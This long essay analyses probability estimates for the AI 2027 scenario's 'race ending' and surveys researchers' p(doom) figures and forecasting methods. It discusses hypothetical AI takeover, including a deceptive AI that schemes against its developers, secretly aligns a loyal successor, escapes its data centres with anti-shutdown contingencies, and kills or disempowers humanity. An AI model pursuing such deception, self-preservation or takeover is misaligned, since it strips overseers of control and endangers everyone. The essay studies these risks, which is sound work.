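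Kokotajlo conceded more. His gut feeling was that real events will be less tidy than AI 2027 describes, because history usually is and because the team was under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. He still thought the situation would be grim once the company and the American government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, since the AI would be both more skilled and in a stronger position.

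Kokotajlo and Buterin also disagree about what kind of defence to build. Buterin would rather make people harder to harm than hunt down attackers, because an AI could turn a central system for hunting threats against the people it was meant to protect. Kokotajlo agrees when both options are available, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the priority has to be making sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. Both accept that there would be more time to build defences if superintelligence arrived later.

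Buterin's strongest point may be about deterrence. An attack doesn't have to fail completely to be a bad idea for an AI that already has nearly everything. Let *f* be the chance that an attack goes wrong badly enough to cost the AI its position, and *q* the chance that people, left alone, would ever manage to take that position away. An AI with no feelings about people either way would attack only if

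q + c > f

where *c* is again the tiny cost of sparing them. Since *c* is less than a billionth, the decision comes down to whether people are more dangerous alive than under attack. Air filters raise *f* and hardly change *q*, because nobody can storm a data centre with an air filter. An army would raise both. This favours Buterin's kind of defence even if it could save only some people. But if Demski is right that the AI would have a nearly foolproof method, *f* would also be close to zero, and even a slight fear of people could tip the balance.

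### Takeover without extinction

If the AI doesn't kill nearly everyone, people most likely live on without power. The scenario describes this kind of life in 2029. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people receive a luxurious basic income, but leaders only appear to lead. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity. If Consensus-1 had kept building around people, these conditions might have lasted indefinitely.

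Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house people in a shelter. By his estimates, about three in four takeovers leave survivors, but even in those, more than a third of people die on average. He also expects the long-run future to be much less good, because AIs would control nearly all the resources within reach.

Many published estimates don't separate extinction from disempowerment. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher who expects humans to live in comfortable captivity could give the same answer as one who expects them to die. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment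 as separate outcomes, but gives no probability for extinction.

In RAND's analysis, a few thousand survivors could rebuild because the danger passes. After a takeover, the AI would still be there, and people could rebuild only as far as it allowed.

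## Which steps the authors and the critics doubt most

Nobody seems to have published a probability for each of the seven steps. Most people who give a number give their p(doom), an overall best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean human extinction by it and others include the collapse of civilisation, and there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore expect quite different futures. The race ending is only one route to doom, so a person's p(doom) should be higher than their probability for the race ending.

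### The authors' overall figures

Kokotajlo's best-known estimate is a 70% probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The *New York Times* reported it in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027 came out, in an article about OpenAI insiders who accused the company of recklessness. The estimate was not tied to a date or a particular scenario, and catastrophic harm can fall well short of extinction. People still quote it when discussing AI 2027. In a question-and-answer session with the team on Astral Codex Ten, a reader put the p(doom) of people like Alexander and Kokotajlo at "numbers like 20-70%".

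Kokotajlo's latest statement is vaguer. In a late July 2026 interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he said that under current race conditions people were more likely than not to lose control of AI. That could mean 55% or 90%, and it covers every way of losing control, whatever the AI does with people afterwards. His median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the scenario.

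Lists of p(doom) figures credit Lifland with 35–40%, but they give no date or definition, so the number is hard to compare with others. His answers on AXRP are more useful because the questions were narrower, though he said he was confused about the largest one, whether alignment will go well. Larsen's published figures concern only what goals an AI might have, and Dean doesn't seem to have given any.

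### Alexander's estimates

Scott Alexander has been far more forthcoming. His 2026 list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten includes the estimates from step 1, which are a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity, and a 50% chance if there are only ordinary corporate incentives. He also thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has plenty of computing power and years to work than with a mediocre team that the company treats as an afterthought.

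If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned or loyal to an abhorrent regime, or a nuclear war or an engineered disease might come first. If every AI that wanted to eliminate humanity did so, his two figures would give

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

But wanting to eliminate humanity is not the same as doing it. Let *d* be the chance that an AI which wants to does. The total is then

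0.20*d* + (1 − 0.20*d*) × 0.30 = 0.30 + 0.14*d*

so it would be 37% if *d* were one half. Past the point of no return *d* should be high, but another AI might still intervene, or the first might decide that killing everyone wasn't worth the risk.

The race ending falls within the first 20%. Alexander also gives 20% as his overall p(doom), so he seems to exclude the other permanent losses. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship as doom could report 44% from the same numbers. If people avoid an AI takeover, the AI Futures Project's team guesses that the chance of a company's chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%.

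Alexander's 40% chance of a well-designed American-Chinese pause might suggest cutting his 20% figure to 12%. He considered this but kept 20%, because pauses are more likely in worlds where things are already going well and because a pause mostly delays the danger. He puts the figure a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it if a pause is possible, and rounds both to 20%. He also gives a 50% chance of a serious warning shot before the point of no return.

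His doubts about the race ending are mostly about its speed. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates several gaps:

| Gap, counted from AGI | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
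| Until AI is smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Until the point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He calls the last row a hand-wavey combination of other estimates. The equivalent gap in the scenario is a matter of months, well inside the fastest quarter of his range. In the story he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He says he hasn't changed his mind, since his timelines were already longer than the typical team member's when AI 2027 came out.

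### Other people's figures and the surveys

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10% (TechSpot, 2026). He considered the risk from current models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. In a 2026 online discussion, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about how many people would die in one.

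Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, shows how much such numbers depend on method. Liam Robins, a blogger, worked through eleven claims that would each undercut the case for doom and arrived at 42.22%. He then gave a 60% weight to the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, who had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%:

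0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With an 80% weight on the superforecasters, the same inputs would give about 9%. Robins had published 3.38% a year earlier. His unadjusted estimate had risen only from about 37.5% to 42.22%, so most of the fivefold increase came from changing how he combined it with other considerations.

The superforecasters' figures come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Besides the 0.88%, the median estimates were 0.1% by 2030 and 2.4% by 2100. The race ending kills far more than a tenth of humanity and happens by mid-2030, so by these estimates its probability is below one in a thousand.

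Robins had reasons not to defer to them completely. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it did so in July 2025. That error is a strong reason to doubt their forecasts of how fast AI improves, but a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of whether a capable AI would turn on people. The survey gives no breakdown by step, so nobody can tell whether their low figures come from expecting capable AI to arrive late, expecting alignment to be easy, or being confident that people would survive.

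AI researchers are more worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023. Respondents asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that contains it, so the wording alone shifted the median by as much as many real disagreements would.

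Individual estimates vary even more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier contest between specialists and superforecasters, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero.

### The published credences

The table lists the overall figures first, starting with the most recent, and then the narrower ones in the order of the steps they concern. "All" means the whole chain or any other route to the same result.

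| Who and when | Question | Figure | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | over 10% | All |
| Robins, August 2026 | p(doom) | 17% | All |
| Superforecasters, May–June 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.1% | All |
| Alexander, 2026 | p(doom) | 20% | All |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% | All |
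| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | All |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | People lose control of AI under current race conditions | over 50% | 1–5 |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | about 35% | 1–5 |
| Alexander, 2026 | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | 20% | 1–3, and the motive in 7 |
| Lifland, 2026 | An AI comes to value power and the like for their own sake | 10–20% | Part of 1 |
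| Robins, August 2026 | People identify a misaligned AI and stop it taking over | 30% | Against 2 |
| Gatlen, 2025 | Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 well enough in a month | 7.4% | 3 |
| Gatlen, 2025 | DeepCent-2 has enough influence to get a bargain instead of a fight | 69.9% | 5 |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI can survive without humans within ten years | over 50% | 6 |
| Lee, 2026 | The same, within twenty years | under 10% | 6 |
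| Lifland, 2026 | A misaligned AI kills all humans | under 50% | 7 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction, given an AI takeover | 25% | 7 |

Step 4 has no row of its own. The closest estimate is Alexander's for the gap between AGI and the point of no return. It includes the time AI needs to spread through government and the economy, but doesn't address whether officials would hand over power to a misaligned AI. The estimates for step 2 are almost as indirect. Robins's 30% also counts cases where people stop the AI well after the first warning signs, and Alexander's figures for a warning shot and a pause concern the whole world rather than a committee reviewing Agent-4's test results.

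### Where the authors are confident

Lifland told AXRP that the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that are running everything. Readers could take this to mean that the authors doubt only the date and misalignment and consider all the late steps nearly certain, which is roughly right for step 6. Lifland thinks people are "basically screwed" by the end of 2027, regardless of when the robots arrive.

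His remark doesn't support the same conclusion about step 4, because it assumes that officials would come to defer. The authors' confidence in that assumption comes from a separate argument, that AI would be too useful to refuse.

Lifland is less sure of step 5 than the story suggests. He told Filan he was quite uncertain how correlated success or failure at alignment would be across three equally capable companies. If all three companies' AIs were misaligned, he thought they could probably cooperate, though this was unclear and would depend on how similar their goals were. He also now expects a close race, so the question matters more than it did in AI 2027.

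Step 7 contradicts the reading. "Overdetermined" describes whether people could stop the AI, not whether it would kill them all. By the authors' own figures, the chance that it would kill everyone is about 50% at most, so they are less confident about extinction, the most famous event in their scenario, than about the takeover that makes it possible.

### Where the critics disagree

Buterin also doubts step 7, but he doubts that the attack would work, while Lifland doubts the motive. Each is fairly confident about the part the other doubts, so someone persuaded by both doubts would give step 7 a much lower probability than either man does.

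Max Harms, in MIRI's commentary, has few doubts about any step. He expects many alarms, all ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them, and he doubts that Trump or Xi would take misalignment very seriously. He thinks leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight, not a fundamentally different kind of mind. He also expects AIs at Agent-4's level to escape their data centres and set up contingencies that trigger if anyone tries to shut them down. Countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might then host the AIs in return for their help. If he is right, everyone might still have died even if the vote at step 2 had gone 6–4 the other way.

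Harms disagrees more about method. He doesn't think an AI in Consensus-1's position would need a bioweapon. It could adopt tools more efficient than people, then domesticate the remaining people, tell them to kill themselves, or use ordinary robots to kill them where necessary. His best guess in April 2025 was that everyone would be "(effectively) dead" within about six years, where "effectively" allows for domestication.

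He calls the race ending the only realistic path in comparison with the slowdown ending, which he thinks relies on wildly optimistic miracles. Both endings could still be unlikely, so the comparison doesn't give a probability for either. His uncertainty is largely about dates. He thought loss of control was most likely to come in 2028, but expected wars, regulation or other surprises to push the median to 2030 or 2031. If the world reached 2050 without handing itself over to AI or suffering some other huge disaster, he thought it would probably be safe.

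The blogger Gatlen most doubts the middle of the chain. Besides the low figure for step 3, he gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them into another system with over 99% accuracy. In the scenario, the two AIs strike their bargain in 2028 and replace themselves in 2029. The 69.9% in the table therefore overstates how likely he thinks their deal is, because it covers only whether DeepCent-2 has the influence to bargain, assuming that negotiating costs nothing. He is more pessimistic than the authors about what follows. He treats their slow takeover as the least that a misaligned AI could manage and expects a system like Agent-5 to move much faster.

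A reader in the Astral Codex Ten session had the opposite reaction and found everything up to the end of 2027 much more believable than what follows. The reader pointed out that bottlenecks hold back chip production in the scenario but seem to vanish for robots, medicine and manufacturing in 2028. This doubt about step 6, which Timothy Lee has argued at length, mostly affects the date.

More people doubt step 7 than any other step, and Lifland, Greenblatt and Buterin all put its probability below one half. Step 1 is the next most doubted. The authors admit that they chose misalignment on judgement, and Alexander's 20% is low mainly because he is hopeful about alignment. Gatlen's 7.4% is the lowest figure for any single step, but it is one blogger's intuition about a one-month deadline, and a slower Agent-4 might have a year. Step 4 isn't safe to assume just because nobody has put a number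 on it. Critics have attacked it less, perhaps because it depends on how governments behave and most people who publish such estimates work on AI.

### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, is a recommendation, and its title does not mean that the team has moved its forecast back by thirteen years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes it as a wish list and a positive vision. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that bans runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. The race remains the default, about two years later than in *AI 2027*.

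The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. Suppose the chance is 50% without a deal. A 5% chance of Plan A would lower the overall figure to about 48%, and a 20% chance would lower it to 43%. The plan would matter a great deal if governments adopted it, but the authors think governments probably won't, so it barely changes their forecast.

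Plan A fits the pattern in their doubts. Its main measures, slower development and full publication of AI research, apply before any company has an Agent-4, so they concern steps 1 to 3. The AI Futures Project lists Greenblatt as one of Plan A's six authors, so the team now includes someone with a published estimate that most AI takeovers would leave survivors.

Alexander is not on that list, and his 40% for a well-designed pause is at least twice the authors' figure for Plan A, though a pause could take forms other than Plan A. He gives only a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a good pause if the United States decided to open them today. Most of his 40% therefore depends on a later government, or on an accident bad enough to change minds before AI passes the point of no return.

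## From seven credences to one probability

Since nobody has published a figure for each of the seven steps, readers who want a probability for the race ending have to supply their own. The chain rule of probability then combines them:

P(race ending) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

Here p₁ is the probability of step 1, and each later p is the probability of its step given that all the earlier steps happen. The rule is exact even if the steps aren't independent. People who argue about it mostly disagree over whether anyone can estimate the conditional probabilities well.

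### What the multiplication does

| Every link at | Chance of the race ending |
|---|---|
| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks each of the seven steps is likely, at 80%, has to accept that the race ending is unlikely, at 21%. For the race ending to be as likely as not, seven equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 91%. Someone who has no idea about any step and gives each one 50% gets a total below 1%, which wrongly looks like a confident opinion.

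These totals assume the entry condition, an AI that does research better than any human. If such an AI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date, the 21% becomes about 13% for chains that begin by then.

The least likely link can raise the total the most, because raising a link from *p* to certainty multiplies the total by 1/*p*. For example, a chain with six links at 90% and one at 30% has a total probability of 16%. Proof that the 30% step will happen would raise the total to 53%, while proof of one of the others would raise it only to 18%. Two people who want to settle a disagreement should therefore usually start with the least likely link.

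Evidence against a link affects the total differently. Halving any link's probability halves the total, whether the link started at 30% or 90%, and showing that any one link is impossible reduces the total to zero.

### Links with a common cause

The easiest mistake is to estimate how likely each step looks from today and multiply the answers. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI soon becomes far more capable than people and every link has a 95% chance. In the other, AI's advantage stays small and every link has a 40% chance. From today, each link looks like the average, 67.5%, and multiplying seven of those gives

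0.675⁷ ≈ 6%

But the true chance is the average of the two worlds' totals:

½ × 0.95⁷ + ½ × 0.4⁷ ≈ 35%

The shortcut is wrong by a factor of more than five, because each step that happens is evidence about which world we are in.

| Step | Chance seen from today | Chance of being in the dangerous world, once the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the step, once the earlier steps have happened |
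|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 50% | 68% |
| 2 | 68% | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 68% | 85% | 87% |
| 4 | 68% | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% | 93% |
| 6 | 68% | 99% | 94% |
| 7 | 68% | 99% | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives 35%, as it should. In this example, 95% is the right answer for step 7, though it might look reckless.

In the real chain, how far the AI exceeds humans is a plausible common cause of steps 3, 4 and 7. A very large gap would help the AI solve successor alignment, hide the solution, win over officials and plan an attack that works. Similarly, the character of the people in charge links steps 2, 3 and 4, and the speed of AI progress links steps 2, 3 and 5.

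Common causes can also make the simple product too high. If alignment is very hard, step 1 becomes more likely, but Agent-4 also has more trouble aligning Agent-5. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that steps 1 and 3 have probabilities of 90% and 30% if it is hard, and 30% and 90% if it is easy. Each step averages 60%, which gives a product of 36%, but the chance of both is 27% in either case. Raising every later figure to adjust for correlation would therefore be a mistake for this pair.

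### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Some people who worry about AI distrust forecasts that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky attacked one that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

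Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Silver had probably not imagined what he would believe about Trump after watching him win for months. He thought that even people who know they need conditional probabilities tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. He added that people often ignore other ways of reaching the same result and drift towards middling probabilities, so a forecaster who is uncomfortable writing 90% can make anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

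Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his response to a report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Soares wrote that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps, about 1.5% for six, and about 0.8% for the seven of the race ending. He thought that if the world gets through the early stages of a list written in advance, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the probabilities for the later stages should be extreme.

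Carlsmith replied that some claims really are long conjunctions, such as the prediction that a person will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. He agreed that common causes matter and thought a good argument would make them separate premises. But he couldn't find many in his own argument, since how easy alignment is seemed to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

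Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had broken down the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that businesses estimate this way all the time. He argued that a company can predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product much better by estimating each step in between than by guessing the total. Yudkowsky's case rested on Silver's error and Kaufman's estimate, and only Silver's forecast has had a clear result. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method constantly.

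Another reader illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's figures, which implied about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there ought to be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be better at reviving people. Adjusting some thirty later figures for such a surprise is hard even for someone who is trying to do it.

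The product of the conditional probabilities should be the same however many steps the chain is divided into. A person who gives every step 70% out of habit gets 8% with seven steps, 17% with five and 34% with three, and at least two of those totals must be wrong. To check for this, someone estimating the race ending could put a single probability on steps 3 to 5 together, then compare it with the product of their three separate probabilities.

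### Ten conditional steps to below 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* to estimate the chance that AI will be able to do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%.

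Five of their ten steps concern technology. Someone has to invent the algorithms (60%), find a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%), get running costs below $25 an hour (16%), build cheap and capable robots (60%) and expand the production of chips and power enormously (46%). These probabilities multiply to about 1%. The other five steps are avoiding derailment by regulation, by a delay that AI itself causes, by war, by a pandemic and by a depression. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, which brings the result for all ten steps to 0.4%.

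Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. They said they had guarded against the two usual errors by choosing steps general enough to cover most routes and by making each probability conditional on the earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does. Conditioning also lowered some of their figures, because they thought war would be more likely in such a world. A country like Russia, for instance, might lash out if its rival's AI threatened its exports and its army.

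The defence answers the charge that they made an arithmetic mistake, but it can't show that they updated far enough. A sceptic should question the 16% for running costs, since AI that learns faster than people might be expected to help design cheaper chips. They considered this, but judged that hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain and would improve no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years, because the physics of semiconductors would limit even a clever AI. Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, and until then a critic has to dispute that estimate, not just call the whole chain a fallacy.

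Anyone who gives the race ending low probabilities can use the same defence. But to estimate step 4, they have to imagine a world in which an AI has already schemed, stayed in use despite the evidence, and secretly built a loyal successor. Few people who had seen all that would still be confident that the AI could not win over a cabinet.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), the report that Soares criticised, is the published work most like the seven-link chain. It splits the danger into six premises, all to come true by 2070, and gives each a credence conditional on the ones before. The first three are that people will be able to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks; that they will have strong reasons to build it; and that building a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways will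 be much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use. The other three are that some of these systems will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces what humanity's future can be worth.

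His figures came to about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%. Raising each of his first five credences by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) would be enough to double the product.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to assign their own probabilities to the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the reviewers, years before AI 2027 was published. The company Good Judgment later put the questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their combined figures from May 2023.

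| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 80% | 5% |
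| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5% | 44% | 30% | 0.2% |
| **Their own overall figure** | 5% | 65% | 30% | 1% |

The bottom two rows are the check described above. Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to his overall figure. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage worry in his review, gave an overall figure 21 points higher than the product of his premise probabilities. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their medians, though part of that gap may come from taking the median for each premise separately. In both cases where the two figures differ, the multiplied one is lower, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

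The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to powerful AI arriving and to safe versions being hard to build. They thought the later steps less likely than he did, especially the damage growing into a permanent loss of power, to which they gave 5% and Kokotajlo gave 95%. Carlsmith points out that their 40% on the last premise is partly a judgement about ethics, because the premise concerns whether a future run by AIs would be bad.

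The reviewers' overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from a reviewer who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. The highest came from Soares, who preferred three premises, which he put at 85%, 95% and 95%. When he used all six he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to condition fully.

Carlsmith's chain is much broader than the race ending. Any company in any country could make the mistake, no robot economy or pact between two AIs is needed, and it includes outcomes in which people lose power but survive. Anyone with consistent opinions should therefore give it a higher probability than the race ending over the same period. Lifland's review also gives a 35–40% probability of an existential catastrophe of any kind caused by AI, which is probably the source of the undated p(doom) that lists attribute to him.

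### When a link breaks

Even if one step in the chain doesn't happen, the outcome could still be catastrophic. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith had asked how humanity might fail to avoid catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. He thought the first framing could bias everybody's estimates of the risk downwards.

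Soares had a similar idea. He reversed the argument and listed things humanity might need to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. As an illustration, not his own estimate, he suggested that someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival 22.5% likely. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. It is worth trying both framings, because the same modest person can end up calm with one and desperate with the other.

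Both objections apply to the race ending if somebody uses its probability as a p(doom). If the committee had voted to shelve Agent-4, for example, DeepCent could have built something similar a few months later. The chance of a lasting AI takeover is therefore

P(takeover) = P(race ending) + the sum, over all seven links, of (chance that this link is the first to break) × (chance of a takeover anyway)

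In the table, every link has an 80% chance, and the third column is invented.

| First link to break | Chance | Takeover anyway | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misalignment | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 2. Warnings ignored | 16% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 3. Successor alignment | 12.8% | 50% | 6.4% |
| 4. Government dependence | 10.2% | 40% | 4.1% |
| 5. No AI on the human side | 8.2% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 6. Robot economy | 6.6% | 90% | 5.9% |
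| 7. Killing | 5.2% | 100% | 5.2% |

The last column adds up to 28%. Together with the 21% for the race ending itself, that makes the chance of a takeover about 49%. The figures for steps 6 and 7 are high because people have already lost control by then. Preventing an early step helps far more than preventing a late one, since a company whose AI is loyal has usually avoided a takeover, at least for a while.

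The race ending's probability is thus only a floor for the probability of AI catastrophe. Somebody could put the race ending at 2% and still reasonably think a takeover more likely than not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders drew too much from their 0.4% when they concluded that the fundamental problems of alignment and existential risk would not become pressing within twenty years. They had read the contest question as being about cheap AI doing ordinary work on a large scale. They set aside superintelligence that destroys humanity with a single exceptional feat, and agreed that cost hardly matters in that case. Their chain could therefore be right about the economy without bearing much on that danger.

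### The cost of detail

People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one because they can picture it. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone therefore rates the detailed version as more likely. The detailed version can't be more likely, because the vague one is true whenever the detailed one is.

The seven links at 80% each give 21%. AI 2027 also has many details, and I add three of them here with invented odds, each given what came before. A 30% chance that it all happens by mid-2030 lowers the total to 6%, a 50% chance that the AI's partner is the leading Chinese model lowers it to 3%, and a 5% chance that the weapon is a dormant infection triggered by a spray lowers it to about 0.16%. The danger is still the same, because almost all of the lost probability has gone to slightly different stories with the same ending.

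The probability of the race ending therefore depends on how many of the story's details have to come true. Step 5 is fairly likely if it means that no comparable AI helps people, but much less likely if it means that two AIs, one American and one Chinese, merge into a third. Splitting a step into parts, by contrast, doesn't change its probability. If officials have a 90% chance of consulting the AI every day, and an 89% chance of deferring to it once they do, the probability of step 4 is still about 80%.

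Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted a related problem with choosing a starting guess. They listed 20 ways for transformative AI to miss the 2043 deadline and two ways for it to arrive in time, which suggests a starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9%. Had they listed two ways to miss it and 20 ways to meet it, they noted, the same reasoning would have given 91%. Likewise, a critic who lists fifty ways for the race ending to fail to happen can't infer its probability from their number, and has to estimate how likely each one is.

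### Two people who both give 9%

Two people can give the race ending the same probability but disagree about which steps are unlikely, as in these two invented chains. An alignment optimist gives step 1 30% and step 2 50%, believing that companies will probably build a loyal AI and would probably stop using a disloyal one. The optimist sees little hope after that and gives every later step 90%. A survival optimist gives the first five steps 90% each, then 50% for the robot economy and 30% for the killing. Both chains multiply to 8.9%. The table shows how each person's estimate of the race ending changes as the steps happen.

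| Steps that have happened | Alignment optimist | Survival optimist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 1–2 | 59% | 11% |
| 1–3 | 66% | 12% |
| 1–4 | 73% | 14% |
| 1–5 | 81% | 15% |
| 1–6 | 90% | 30% |

They also differ on how likely an AI takeover is. The chance that the first five steps all happen is 11% for the alignment optimist and 59% for the survival optimist, who expects to live under AI rule.

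Their priorities follow from these estimates. A research programme or law that doubled the odds against step 1 would lower the alignment optimist's probability for that step from 30% to about 18%, and the total from 8.9% to 5.2%. Doubling the odds against step 4 would lower that step's probability only from 90% to 82%, and the total to 8.1%. The alignment optimist should therefore put money into training methods, tests that could expose an Agent-4, and people with the authority to act on the results. If a company announced that its best model had schemed against it, this person's total would more than triple.

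The survival optimist gets the same large reduction from work on step 7, such as Buterin's defences against disease or research into what would make an AI spare people. But that work doesn't reduce the 59% chance of takeover. Doubling the odds against step 1 alone would lower that chance only to 54%, and doubling them against all five steps would lower it to 37%. No single project is enough for someone who minds losing control as much as dying. Waiting to act until the estimate of the race ending rises would also be a mistake, because it doesn't reach 30% until the robots can run the economy, and people have already lost control by then.
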